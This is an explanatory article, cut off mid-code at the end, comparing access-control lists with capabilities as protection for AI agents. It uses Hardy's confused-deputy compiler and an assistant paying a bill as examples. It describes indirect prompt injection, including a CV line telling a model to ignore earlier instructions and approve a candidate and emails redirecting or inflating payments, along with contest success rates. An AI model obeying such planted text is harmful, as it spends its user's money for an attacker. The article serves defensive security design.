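# Capability-based security versus access-control lists for software agents

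## The problem of a program that acts for someone else

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with which people and programs may take which actions, such as reading a file, changing a record or spending from an account. It developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, where many people ran programs on one machine and one person's mistake or malice could ruin another's work. Software agents are a new kind of case for it. An agent is a program, now usually driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions on a person's behalf. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things such as send an email or make a payment.

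Some mechanism has to decide which of those requests to allow. An access-control list (ACL) checks who is making the request. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in a stated way, so access depends on what the requester holds. A provenance rule checks which inputs led to the request. All three address the same problem, which is that a program acting for someone else needs authority, meaning the power to cause effects, and that authority can end up serving a person who was never supposed to have it.

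### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) presented what became the standard picture of access control, a table called the access matrix. Each row represents a subject, which is a person or a program running for one. Each column represents a protected resource. Lampson calls subjects "domains" and resources "objects". Each cell lists what that row's subject may do to that column's resource.

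Here is a small one for a woman called Alice, who has an assistant program that can read her email and make payments.

| | Alice's mailbox | Alice's bank account | Electricity company's billing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, send | view, pay | |
| Alice's assistant | read | pay | |
| Electricity company | deliver | | read, write |
| A stranger | deliver | | |

In a table of permissions, the column for the bank account reads "Alice: view, pay; Alice's assistant: pay". If the bank keeps that list with the account and checks it on every request, the bank is using an ACL. The assistant's row reads "mailbox: read; bank account: pay". If the assistant itself holds those entries in a form that nobody can forge, each entry is a capability. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) compares a capability to a ticket, since whoever presents it needs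 no other proof of permission.

Lampson split the table up because most of its cells are empty, so storing the whole thing wastes space. The columns and the rows hold the same facts, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that choosing between them is more than a storage decision, partly because the table is a snapshot. It leaves out how entries change and how a program comes to name a resource.

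An ACL also depends on knowing for certain who is making a request. Lampson uses an imaginary machine, whose programs communicate only by messages, to show how a system can guarantee this. Suppose program number 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9. The recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds 6389 itself, and the sender can't alter it. So the recipient can be sure which program sent the message, but it doesn't learn why or on whose behalf.

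The table lists only what each subject may do directly. The stranger in the bottom row may deliver mail to Alice and do nothing else, so the stranger has no direct access to her money. But a stranger who can steer the assistant can also use the assistant's permissions, including any access it has to Alice's money.

### Hardy's compiler

The classic case of such steering is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems architect Norm Hardy told it as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. The story is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers and offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and customers started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT. They could also specify a file to receive debugging output.

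Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file called (SYSX)STAT. The compiler needed its own permission to do this, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in the directory where it was stored. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

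Then a customer found out that name and supplied it as the place to put the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there and allowed it, because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from both the licence and the customer, who lent it his own rights by running it. It was supposed to use the licence when it wrote statistics and the customer's rights when it wrote debugging output, but it could only give a file name, with no way to specify which authority it was using. The misuse happened even though nobody broke in and every check ran. This is why a program is called a "confused deputy" when someone leads it into using its legitimate authority for a party who lacks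 that authority.

Hardy considers three obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and some people had a legitimate right to put files there. It could refuse to write (SYSX)BILL by name, but that would leave the directory's other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

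Tymshare eventually added a system call for "switching hats", which let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. With the customer's authority, the request to open (SYSX)BILL would have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files had permissions too. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs. His solution was to use capabilities, so that a customer would pass the program a file's designation together with the right to write to that file.

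The general name for what went wrong at Tymshare is ambient authority, which is authority that applies to whatever a program names because of the program's identity, without the program having to present any particular right. Miller and colleagues describe it as authority that its user exercises but does not select, and compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if it finds the person worthy. Ordinary Unix file permissions work like this. A program asks to open a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The compiler's licence was also ambient, so it covered (SYSX)BILL as soon as anyone got the compiler to use that name.

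Two older ideas help to locate the fault. A reference monitor, which goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), is the component that checks every security-relevant action before it takes effect. Least authority, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "least privilege", is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its current task needs.

Tymshare's operating system did the monitor's job here, since it checked the request and the request passed. Tymshare did worse on least authority, because the compiler needed access to one file and got access to a whole directory. A licence for (SYSX)STAT alone would have protected the billing records, but it would not have fixed the confusion. Hardy reminds anyone attempting a fix without capabilities that (SYSX)STAT needs protecting too, and a customer who typed that name would still have wiped out the statistics.

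*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the story to a definition. Write (o, r) for a privilege, where o is an object and r a right over it, and Priv(X) for the set of privileges that X has. A user U and a deputy D make a confused deputy when all of the following hold:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of that request, D exercises (o, r).

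In the Tymshare case, o is (SYSX)BILL and r is the right to write to it. A case can meet the definition without a forged identity or a bug in the checking code.

### What an AI agent adds

The customer at Tymshare controlled only one value, a file name. Fixed code determined where that name was used and everything else the compiler did. When a language model drives an agent, the text the agent reads can affect which tool it calls, what values it passes, and whether it makes another call. The agent often can't avoid reading text from strangers, because its job, such as handling incoming email, requires it.

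Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only has to write a document that the system will later read. Security people call this indirect prompt injection.

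David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because database software can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation. It takes in one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some passages as data, or train the model to give less weight to instructions that appear inside documents, and David C grants that such measures make attacks harder. But he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem completely, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". That is a stronger claim than Hardy's, since Hardy thought a better-designed system would remove the cause of his compiler's confusion.

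*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

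Entrants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers would have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do. But nearly every scenario also required the attack to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, which makes success harder. The models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. The contest has also continued, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with unintended financial transactions among the harms that entrants try to cause.

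A more recent benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), gives a worse average. A language model acting as judge rated 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, and a rule-based check found 15.4%. The judge rated 8.4% of runs as compromised for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Both are small, cheap models, so the average is probably a poor guide to the best available ones. But many companies will choose such models for an assistant that sorts email all day.

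### Alice's electricity bill

Alice's electricity company emails her a bill for £84.20, and she asks her assistant to pay it. If all goes well, the assistant finds the email, reads the amount and the account to pay, and makes a tool call asking the bank to send £84.20 from Alice's account to the company's.

Suppose an attacker can get text in front of the assistant, by tampering with the bill or by sending another email that the assistant reads during the task. The attacker could change the account, so that the £84.20 goes to the attacker, or the amount, so that the company receives £98, which is £13.80 too much. Neither request would look odd, because people do pay new accounts and £98 is an ordinary sum for electricity.

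*AutoDojo* (2026) includes a test very much like case (a). A user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The file also contains an instruction, signed with the user's name, to send money to the attacker's account before doing anything else.

Suppose the bank checks only who made the request. It looks up the assistant in the list for Alice's account, finds "pay", and allows the payment.

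| Request | Who is asking | Account to be paid | Amount | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice wanted | Alice's assistant | Electricity company's | £84.20 | passes |
| (a) Account changed | Alice's assistant | Attacker's | £84.20 | passes |
| (b) Amount changed | Alice's assistant | Electricity company's | £98.00 | passes |

The check has two inputs, the subject (the assistant) and the resource (Alice's bank account). Both are the same on every line, so the result must be too. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Stronger authentication would not help, since the assistant really is the one making the request.

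Alice's assistant fits the four-part definition if U is the attacker, D the assistant, and (o, r) the right to pay from Alice's account. The third condition fits only loosely, because the attacker just sends an email, which the model treats as a request. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the party without permission is the agent's own user, such as an employee who asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. Alice is allowed to spend her own money, so under that usage hers would be some other kind of attack. The wider sense seems closer to the point of Hardy's story, and it better suits agents that read other people's text.

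Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits that developers use to build agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which deals directly with payments. All three restrict which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether anybody approved the particular account or amount in a call. In a demonstration against a mock merchant, LangChain's standard code carried out a made-up model output that redirected payouts to an account called acct_ATTACKER_999, because the code checked only that the account number was well-formed.

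This is a preprint by one independent researcher, it concerns default settings, and developers can add the missing check themselves. The "capability gates" in its title are lists of permitted tools, a much looser sense of "capability" than Hardy's. Mellafe Zuvic also tested two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini, on a simulated payment assistant with a message in the style of business email fraud. Each model attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten of its trials.

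Replacing the bank's list with a capability would not by itself protect Alice. If the capability allowed any payment from Alice's account, the assistant would present it with all three requests and the bank would honour them all. To stop (a) or (b), a rule has to depend on the account and the amount, or on the email they came from.

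## The case for capabilities

The word "capability" dates from 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, described a hypothetical operating system for a computer that runs several people's programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability machines, Dennis and Van Horn wanted one mechanism to handle sharing between programs, protection, debugging and the naming of objects. Combining naming with protection is still the core idea. Looking back at Tymshare, Hardy saw it as a sign of poor design that one mechanism specified which file the compiler should write to and another authorized the write.

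### One table, two systems

Many computer scientists have treated ACLs and capabilities as two ways of storing the same table of permissions. Miller and colleagues call this view the Equivalence Myth, and to show that they hadn't invented it, they had the security researcher David Wagner say on the record that he had once held it. They argue that the table omits the rules for changing its entries, so two systems can start with the same table and end up with different ones. Lampson did suggest rules for changing the table, which he called the access matrix, but most people remember and teach only the table.

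Suppose Alice's assistant starts a second program, a sub-agent, to read the electricity bill. The table needs a new row, and somebody has to fill in the cell that lets the sub-agent read mail. In an ACL system, that takes someone with the power to edit the mailbox's list. In a capability system, the assistant can make the same entry by passing on a reference it already holds.

An ACL entry names a subject, while a capability points to a resource. An ACL system therefore needs two sets of names that a capability system can do without. Programs need names for resources, such as file names, and the lists need names for programs, such as user accounts.

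Miller and colleagues grant that the access matrix can describe both access-control lists and capability systems. They argue that describing the matrix's entries doesn't describe a security mechanism, and this seems right. Adding Lampson's rules for changing the entries doesn't make the two systems equivalent, because capability systems use different rules.

The paper then lists seven properties, A to G, on which systems differ. Object-capability systems, in which a capability is a reference to a program or other object, have all seven. Ordinary Unix and Windows NT file permissions have only G.

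### No designation without authority

Property A means that anything a program can use to pick out a resource also carries the right to use it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain the difference this makes with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first command, the program cp receives two file names as text and has to look them up. Since the user could have typed any names, the least authority cp can work with is access to every file the user can open. In the second, the shell (the program that interprets commands) opens both files and hands the program cat two open connections, which are all that cat needs. Unix gives cat the user's full authority anyway, but the command would still work if a system took that authority away.

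A payment tool that takes an account number as text works like cp. So does a sub-agent told to find "the bill from the electricity company", because it needs access to the whole mailbox to search for it. If the assistant instead passes it a reference to that one email, the sub-agent can read the bill and no other message. Miller and colleagues say that no ACL system can have property A, because an ACL keeps the right with the resource and the program has only a name.

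### Dynamic subject creation

Property B means that a running program can create new subjects, each with its own rights. ACLs make this awkward because someone has to keep the names on the lists up to date, which is hard when programs start and stop all the time. Administrators therefore use lasting names, such as user accounts, and every program Alice runs has Alice's rights. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs a window, the player's clicks and perhaps a file for saved games, but with the player's rights could also search the player's email and sell what it finds.

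Suppose the assistant starts one sub-agent to read the bill and another to pay it. If both run under the name "Alice's assistant", the one that reads a stranger's text can also spend Alice's money. With capabilities, the assistant gives the reader a reference to the email and the payer the right to pay. No administrator has to register either sub-agent, and neither leaves a stale entry in an access-control list when it finishes.

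This criticism of ACLs is weaker than the last one. Miller and colleagues, writing in 2003, mark property A "impossible" for ACLs but mark B only as absent "in practice". Lampson's design allowed a subject to be a single running program. An engineer could give every sub-agent a fresh identity and delete it a minute later. The objection would then be the work of updating every list as sub-agents are created and deleted.

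### No ambient authority

Property D means that a program has to select the authority it is using each time it uses one. Hardy's compiler couldn't do this. In March 2026, the capability researcher Alan Karp wrote in reply to Miller (2026), in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He said that many of the people he works with on AI agent safety misread the problem as a bug in the deputy, such as a failure to check its inputs. Jonathan Shapiro added that the deputy has no way to connect the permission it means to use with the resource it is using. Miller then clarified that Shapiro meant systems without capabilities.

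If the compiler held separate capabilities, it could use its own to write its records and the customer's to write the debugging output. But having both doesn't guarantee that it will use the right one. Miller and colleagues point out that someone who tries every key on the ring still risks opening the wrong door for the wrong person. An agent that is refused and then retries with every other credential it can find runs the same risk. To be safe, a program must remember what each capability is for, which is possible only if the capability arrived with some context.

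Any system with property A also has property D. A request has to identify its resource, and under A whatever identifies the resource also carries the right to use it, so each request includes the right it needs. A system can have D without A if it makes programs choose which right to use but still lets them name resources they have no right to use. Miller and colleagues rate systems without D as a "danger" for confused deputies, systems with D but without A as "better" and systems with both as "best".

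Suppose Alice's assistant pays her household bills and also pays invoices for her employer, starting a sub-agent for each job. If both sub-agents run under a single identity with access to both accounts, a payment from the wrong account may go through. If a sub-agent must present a capability for a particular account with each payment, the household sub-agent can't spend the employer's money unless the assistant gave it the capability for the employer's account.

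### The remaining properties

| Property | Do ACLs have it? | What it means when the assistant starts a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | No, in practice | The assistant can share what it holds without gaining control of any resource's whole list |
| E. Composability of authorities | Unspecified | The assistant can put a small program in front of the mailbox and give the sub-agent a reference to that program |
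| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | Unspecified | The sub-agent can pass rights only to programs it already has a reference to |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | Yes | Rights can cover something new, such as an email that arrived a minute ago |

Properties E and F separate object capabilities from the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder compared them to. A person can hand a ticket to anybody, but a program in an object-capability system can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach. This limit makes it possible to confine a program, and a go-between like the one in row E makes it possible to withdraw access later.

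Property G rules out some things that are also called capabilities. "POSIX capabilities", a feature of some Unix systems, are a fixed set of permissions. One of them, CAP_CHOWN, lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. A list of permitted tools, like the ones Mellafe Zuvic found in agent toolkits, works in much the same way. It can allow payments in general, but it has no entry for a particular bill that arrives today.

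The people who chose these seven properties also build object-capability systems, which have all seven. On a cryptography mailing list, Leichter complained that the paper picks examples that suit capabilities, and that some of them have mirror-image examples that favour ACLs. Academic referees also rejected the paper. In an argument on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Miller (2009) maintained that nobody disputed the weaknesses of ACLs any more and that published work had refuted every claimed weakness of capabilities. He asked what more anyone needed to call the matter settled. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple had objected that the papers Miller cited mostly show that capability systems can do various things that ACL systems can do, which doesn't settle how to design secure systems.

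Stachowiak makes the stronger argument in that exchange. A paper may go unanswered because it is correct or because its opponents lost interest. But the claim that the two models differ doesn't depend on which one is better.

### Close's argument about three parties

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories, makes the stronger claim that the ACL model can't produce correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals (parties with their own rights). It argues that the model fails because information needed for the decision is lost when one program sends a message to another.

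Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, from the website that hosts Close's paper, applies the idea to web browsers. When Alice logs in to her bank, the bank gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request to the bank. If she then visits a malicious page, the page can make her browser send the bank a payment request, and the bank receives the same cookie as it would if Alice had made the request herself. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

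The bank usually defends against this by putting an unguessable secret in its payment form and refusing any request without it. The malicious page doesn't have the secret, so it can't construct an acceptable request. According to Waterken's analysis, websites that do this have already moved from ambient to explicit authority, because the secret works as a capability.

Hardy's statistics file shows why writing a better list wouldn't help. Consider two requests:

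1. The compiler writes its own statistics to (SYSX)STAT. The system should allow this.
2. A customer with no right to (SYSX)STAT names it as the place for debugging output, and the compiler tries to write there. The system should refuse.

An access-control list decides each request with a function f(s, o, r), where s is the sender, o is the object and r is the right the sender asks to use. In both cases the decision is f(compiler, (SYSX)STAT, write). As with the bank's check on Alice's payments, the same inputs give the same answer, so the system gets one of the two cases wrong whatever the list contains. Removing the compiler from the list blocks the customer's request but also stops the compiler from recording statistics. This conflict doesn't arise with only two parties, because the sender is acting for itself.

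This argument is valid if f has only those three inputs, but an identity-based system could use more. In *Calculus for Access Control*, a principal can be a combination of several parties, such as the conjunction A ∧ B, which is used when A and B both make the same statement. The bank could put "Alice ∧ Alice's assistant" on its list instead of the assistant alone. A request to pay the attacker would then fail because Alice never made that statement. However, Alice would have to state the payee to the bank herself.

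Another approach, described in *Stack Inspection* and used by Java and .NET, is to check the whole chain of callers. When a program requests a protected resource, the system checks the program that called it, the program that called that one, and so on, and refuses if any of them lacks permission. In Hardy's story, this correctly blocks the second request. Applied strictly, it also blocks the first, because the customer who started the compiler has no right to (SYSX)STAT either. For the system to get both cases right, the compiler would need some way to mark that it is writing the statistics for itself and not for the customer. That mark is a way of selecting an authority, so the repair adds something very like property D.

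A chain of callers also omits code that has finished running, although that code may have influenced what happens next (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, *Beyond stack inspection*, 2007). Similarly, an email that an agent read ten steps ago may still influence what it does. *Access Control Based on Execution History*, by Abadi and Fournet, addresses this problem by making a program's rights depend on the code that has run before. *Quire*, by Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, added provenance mechanisms to Android phones so that one app can't trick another into misusing its privileges.

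All of these systems preserve information that Close says ACLs lose, so his argument doesn't apply to them. It does apply to any list checked only against the last sender's name, such as the bank's list in Alice's case. It also applies to Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called contracts. Miller (2019) says in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* that Ethereum's main access check looks at who sent the message. Whether the other systems still count as "the ACL model" is mostly a matter of definition. A designer who keeps using identities has to carry them along the whole chain, and adding one more name only helps until the chain gets one party longer. Miller made a similar complaint in 2009, that the Origin header, a label on web requests that the browser security researcher Adam Barth had proposed as a defence against request forgery, merely moved the problem.

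The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected Close's paper *ACLs don't*, and his web page for the paper links to the rejection. By the reasoning above, the title overstates the result, which is sound but applies to a narrower, though very common, kind of system.

### How a program can obtain a reference

For capabilities to do better, an attacker must have no way to acquire one by stealth. Miller and Shapiro's model secures this with strict rules. Every program is an object with private contents, objects affect each other only by sending messages along references, and there are four ways for an object to get a reference:

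1. **Initial conditions.** The reference exists when the system starts. Alice sets up her assistant with a reference to her mailbox.
2. **Parenthood.** An object that creates another gets the only reference to it. The assistant starts a sub-agent, and at that moment nothing else can contact the sub-agent.
3. **Endowment.** The creator gives the new object some of its own references. The assistant gives the sub-agent a reference to one email.
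4. **Introduction.** An object that has references to two others sends one of them a message containing its reference to the other. The assistant later sends the sub-agent a reference to Alice's calendar so that it can note the due date.

Parenthood, in which a program receives a capability for whatever it creates, is as old as the word "capability". Course slides from the University of Central Florida list an instruction in Dennis and Van Horn's design that creates a memory segment and adds a capability for it to the requesting computation's list.

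Miller and Shapiro sum up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, nothing inside either group can ever join them, because only an object that already holds references to both could introduce them. A reviewer can therefore trace the references to set an upper limit on what a program might ever reach, without reading its code. This is very useful when the program is a language model whose behaviour nobody can predict from its code.

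The rules also separate references from data. Anyone may hold any piece of data, such as a sentence or an account number in an email, but holding it gives no access to anything. Waterken's unguessable web addresses keep this separation less strictly, because anyone who reads one can use it.

The case for capabilities depends on programs being unable to gain access or communicate except through references they have been given. C++ falls outside this model because a program can turn an ordinary number into a reference. Java does too, because objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other. An agent also falls outside the model if it can run any command under Alice's user account or find her bank password in a file, however carefully its designers chose which references to give it.

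### The compiler and the bill again

In a capability system, Hardy's compiler starts with a reference to the statistics file and no other authority over SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a reference to a file he may write to. The compiler uses the first reference for statistics and the second for debugging output, and never handles a file name.

The attack fails before the compiler writes anything. To make the debugging output overwrite the billing records, the customer must supply a reference to (SYSX)BILL. He has none, nobody who has one will pass it to him, and knowing the file's name doesn't give him access. (SYSX)STAT, which a narrower licence would have left exposed, is protected in the same way. The operating system doesn't need to determine on whose behalf the compiler is writing, so the problem that Close identified doesn't arise.

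Hardy had feared that such a system would fill its storage with capabilities, but he reports that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. He also reports that they performed very well. He was then a senior architect at Key Logic and had worked on KeyKOS, the capability system he describes, so he was an interested party. His story also leaves out how a compiler handles file names in its input. In the 2026 discussion, Matt Rice observed that the files a compiler reads often refer to other files by name, so names matter more there than in most programs, and something has to turn them into references.

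Alice's bill has the same problem, because the email names an account in text. In change (a), the attacker substitutes his own account number. If the bank issued a separate capability for each company Alice pays, each one could move money from her account only to that company.

1. Alice selects the electricity company in her banking app and asks the assistant to pay the bill. The assistant receives a capability to pay that company and a reference to the email.
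2. The assistant reads the email, which contains the attacker's account number and an instruction to pay it.
3. The injection works, and the model decides to pay the attacker.
4. The assistant tries to make the payment. Its only payment capability leads to the electricity company, and the tool call has no field for an account number. The attack fails here.

Capabilities did not prevent step 3. The model was misled just as it would have been under an ACL, but it had no means of acting on the mistake.

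The comparison with Hardy's compiler is less close than it seems, though. Hardy's customer couldn't supply a reference to the billing file because he had no right to it, whereas the attacker in Alice's case has a right to his own bank account. If the bank represented "pay into this account" as a capability, he could give the assistant a genuine one. An assistant with a general capability to spend Alice's money could then combine the two and make the payment. Alice would lose £84.20 even though every designation carried its proper authority (Property A) and every authority was explicitly selected (Property D).

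Her capability protects her in the four steps above because it covers only one payee. Karp says that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. That fits the compiler case, but in the payment case most of the protection comes from the narrowness of the grant. The same capability would still allow change (b), the inflated £98, unless it also limited the amount.

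The protection also depends on Alice having chosen the payee in her banking app, where the assistant could not influence the choice. If she has never paid a company before, no capability for paying it exists yet, and someone has to create one from the account number on the bill. If the assistant can do that by itself, it can create a valid capability from the attacker's number, and the attack works again.

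## How a capability is issued, narrowed, passed on and withdrawn

A capability that permits payments only to the electricity company still lets the assistant pay too much, or pay twice. Suppose that at 10:00 Alice's bank issues a narrower one, which permits one payment of at most £100 to the electricity company before 10:10. The assistant can still pay the inflated bill for £98, because Alice set the limit high enough to allow for a bill she hadn't read. But inflating the bill can now cost her at most £15.80, and the money goes to a company she will have to pay again anyway.

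Payment companies already issue something very similar to a capability. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* documentation contains a one-time allowance with a maximum amount, a currency, a named merchant and an expiry time. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the resulting token as single-use, and Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* has fields for the seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announces a system in which a person reviews the agent's spend request before the agent receives anything it can pay with. The review gives that person the final say over the payee. Stripe also plans to let people set spending limits.

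### What prevents forgery

An operating system can make capabilities unforgeable by keeping them in its kernel, the core part that other programs can't alter. The kernel keeps a list of capabilities for each running program, and the program can refer to them only by their positions in that list. If the right to pay the electricity company is entry 7 in the assistant's list, the assistant asks the kernel to use entry 7. In another program's list, entry 7 is something else or nothing, so the assistant could email the number 7 to a stranger without giving anything away. File descriptors, the numbers that Unix programs use for files they have opened, work almost like this. One difference, according to Miller and colleagues, is that programs pass file descriptors through a channel that an ACL controls.

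A safe programming language can do the same job without a kernel. The capability is an ordinary reference to an object, and the language has no operation that turns a number or text into a reference. Using the capability takes about as much computation as any other call within the program. However, the protection applies only within the language, and it relies on the compiler and runtime.

The bank's computers can't inspect the assistant's kernel or its programming language, so a capability that crosses a network has to be a token, a string of data that the bank can use cryptography to verify it issued.

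In 1984 Boebert argued that capability machines can't keep secrets from flowing to people without clearance. A low-clearance program stores its permission to write to public memory in that same public memory. A high-clearance program reads the permission there and uses it to copy secrets into public memory. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only on systems that don't distinguish capabilities from data, and that nearly all capability systems do. But a network token is data, so the objection applies again. If a language model can read the token, an injected instruction can get the model to include it in an email. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping tokens in the code around the model and out of the text it reads.

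### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The token relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a secret key and a message into a short, random-looking value. Nobody can feasibly compute the value without the key or recover the key from the value.

For Alice's bill, the bank picks a secret root key K and a random identifier n, then computes:

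```
s0 = HMAC(K,  n)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = electricity company")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount ≤ £100")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 10:10")
```

Each result becomes the key for the next line. The macaroon consists of n, the three restrictions (called caveats) in readable text, and the final value s3. The bank gives the macaroon to the assistant but keeps K, s0, s1 and s2 to itself. When the macaroon comes back with a payment request, the bank uses n to find K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s3. It then checks the request against every caveat.

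Now suppose the assistant has read the bill and wants to give a payer sub-agent a lower spending limit. It computes s4 = HMAC(s3, "amount ≤ £84.20"), adds that caveat to the list, and sends s4 in place of s3. Both limits on the amount now apply, so the lower one sets the maximum payment. Adding "amount ≤ £5,000" would therefore have no effect.

The sub-agent can't undo this. If it deletes the last caveat, the bank's calculation will stop at s3 and won't match s4. The sub-agent would have to supply s3 instead, but s3 was the key for the last step and can't be worked out from s4. Editing an earlier caveat also fails, because that changes every later value. This protection works only against someone who never had the earlier value. The assistant still has s3 and can spend up to £100, and if it sends s3 along with s4, the sub-agent can also spend up to £100.

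Narrowing doesn't correct a mistake either. An assistant that believes the inflated bill will write "amount ≤ £98" and pass that on.

The calculation alone can't enforce "once", because it gives the same result however many times someone presents the macaroon. The bank also has to record that it has honoured n. Every narrowed copy carries the same n, so the assistant and the sub-agent can't each make a payment.

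Caveats can also require proof from a third party. Suppose Alice wants to approve the payment in an app that has no connection with the bank. Whoever adds this caveat chooses a new key R and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon, one that the app can decrypt and one that the bank can decrypt. After Alice approves, the app uses R to make a second macaroon, called a discharge. The assistant ties the discharge to the main macaroon by hashing their signatures together, so that a dishonest website that receives the discharge by mistake cannot reuse it. The assistant then presents both macaroons to the bank, which decrypts its copy of R and uses it to check the discharge.

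The main drawback of macaroons is that only the bank can check them, because checking requires K and anyone with K could write a macaroon for anything. Biscuit tokens, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes, use public-key signatures, so other parties can verify them. *AIP* (2026) applies this design to agents. The person or system that starts the work signs an opening block with a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes the token on adds a signed block naming the recipient and the purpose. Verification fails if a block grants more authority than the token already carried.

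Public-key operations are slower than HMACs. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. The gap is smaller with modern signatures.

### Passing it on

An agent that wants to give another agent limited access can carry out the other agent's requests itself, ask the issuer for a narrower token, or narrow its own token. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one online service act for a user at another, has an extension called Token Exchange that takes the second approach, so every handover involves a request to a central server.

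*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) compared Token Exchange with macaroons for chains of agents. Adding one restriction took 0.01 milliseconds with macaroons and 0.30 with Token Exchange, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a thirtyfold speed-up. With ten restrictions already in place, macaroons were ten times faster. In simulated chains of up to 25 agents, where each network trip took 20 milliseconds, Token Exchange took about twice as long overall as macaroons.

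These savings hardly matter yet, because a complete request in their prototype averaged 10.8 seconds and the language model took about ten of those. The better argument for local narrowing is that developers are more likely to do it when it is easy. Birgisson and colleagues say that services using OAuth commonly avoid the extra requests by issuing broad, long-lived tokens, such as one that gives an editor an hour's access to all of a user's photos when it needs only one photo.

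In CAPMAS, each agent adds its own name, the recipient's name, its instructions and the privileges it is passing on. The central server allows an action only if every list of privileges along the chain includes it. Veski and colleagues chose to list what agents may do, rather than what they may not, so that an accidental omission causes only a refusal instead of passing on too many privileges.

The design mostly assumes that the agent software is honest, even if the model misbehaves. A malicious agent could insert the name of a more privileged one, or quietly forward a token meant for somebody else. Veski and colleagues suggest that the network software should write the names, or that every agent should sign its contribution. The design also reduces privacy, because the user's request and the agents' instructions travel with the token in readable text.

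### Switching it off

Some critics of capabilities have said that nobody can take one back. Miller and colleagues call this the Irrevocability Myth. They agree that a program keeps whatever reference it has, but the issuer can arrange beforehand for that reference to become useless. The method, which Redell described in 1974, is to put a small program called a forwarder in front of the resource. Here is one for Alice's bill:

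```
make_bill_payer(pay_electricity):
    on = true
    used = false

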